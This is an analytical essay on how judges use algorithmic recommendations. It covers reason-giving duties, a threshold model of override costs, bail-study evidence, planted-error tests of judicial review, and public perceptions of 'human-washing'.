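Judges already have to give reasons for many decisions. In Europe this duty is part of the right to a fair trial, but it only requires judges to address the arguments that could decide the case. It does not oblige them to mention an algorithm. Some legal scholars want to extend the duty to require judges to state which system they used and at what stage, how they checked the output, whether it changed their first view and, for generative AI, which prompts they wrote. Judges might also have to explain how the system works. Supporters expect this to make judges examine the output more carefully and to give the parties something to challenge.

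Explaining how the system works is the least realistic part. A judge who hardly understands a model would have to copy the supplier's description, and her ruling would suggest an understanding she doesn't have. Reporting the version, the prompts and the checks is more realistic, because software can record them and others can confirm them. Reporting whether the output changed her view falls between the two. The trial judge in *Loomis* answered that question in good faith, but nobody could tell whether the answer was true.

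A narrower rule would require written reasons only when a judge overrides the advice. It might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes following the advice easier. Suppose a judge thinks there is a probability q that a yes-or-no recommendation is wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She should override it when q is above 50 per cent. If writing reasons costs her the equivalent of a share c of the harm from one mistake, she will override it only when

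q > (1 + c) / 2

If c is 0.2, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, so she will follow a recommendation even when she thinks it is 55 per cent likely to be wrong. If she had to write equally long reasons whatever she decided, the effort would not affect her choice and the threshold would return to 50 per cent.

I found no study that tests on judges a rule requiring written reasons for overrides, but related evidence suggests that incentives to follow advice matter. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that laypeople responded to an incentive to follow advice in bail cases but not to an incentive to be right. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared real bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50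 per cent. Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges' reputations, since a judge can point to the advice if someone they release commits a violent crime. A judge who must also write reasons for every override has even more reason to follow the advice.

That would improve decisions where the tool's advice is better than the judge's own judgment, and harm them where it is worse. Written reasons would also help a court show judges which of their grounds for overriding the tool have predicted outcomes. To learn as much about decisions to follow the advice, the court could ask judges to explain their decision in one sentence in a random sample of all cases.

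### Recording a first view and planting errors

Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist where judges can note whether they formed their own analysis before consulting an AI system, and whether they kept a record of it. In some experiments, people who decided first were less likely to follow bad advice, though sometimes they were also less likely to follow good advice.

The record is useful even if deciding first does not improve the decision. Suppose the advice differs from a judge's first view in 200 cases and she changes her mind in 60 of them. The court then knows, without relying on her memory, that the advice changed her mind in 30 per cent of disagreements. The figure may be too low, because people who have written down an answer tend to stick to it. It also does not show whether she changed her mind in the right cases.

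To test whether the safeguards work, a court needs cases in which it knows the advice is wrong. It could take closed cases, change a fact in some of the reports, such as the number of missed hearings, and ask judges to decide the cases at their usual speed. Researchers have tested radiologists similarly, by giving them wrong suggestions. We found no published test of this kind on judges.

The test would need a fair number of cases. If one judge catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent, so the court would learn little about her. If ten judges see 20 errors each and catch 80 of the 200, the court's overall rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, or somewhat more if the judges differ a lot. The court should also include reports without errors, because a judge who doubted everything would catch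 every planted error.

Such a test can measure only whether judges notice wrong facts. Judges who know that some reports contain errors will look harder than usual, so the test would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. If they still miss most of the errors, the court will know that its human review does not work.

### Why public acceptance is a poor test

Courts might hope to learn from the public whether human oversight is good enough. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some read about a decision by a human, some about one by an algorithm, and others about one by a human who received an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

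People considered the algorithm less fair than a human when it decided alone, but just as fair when a human reviewed its recommendation. In a talk on the study, Hermstrüwer said the researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief. A brief review was enough to close the gap. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partially among black liberals.

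The participants judged short descriptions of other people's cases, and someone detained after a 20-second review might feel differently. Even so, the result supports Green's concern. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Public opinion puts little pressure on courts to review algorithmic advice more thoroughly. A thorough review takes more of a judge's time, and if the public considers a brief one equally fair, public opinion gives a busy court no reason to spend the extra time. A survey that finds people satisfied with human oversight doesn't show whether judges ask about missed hearings or only sign the form.
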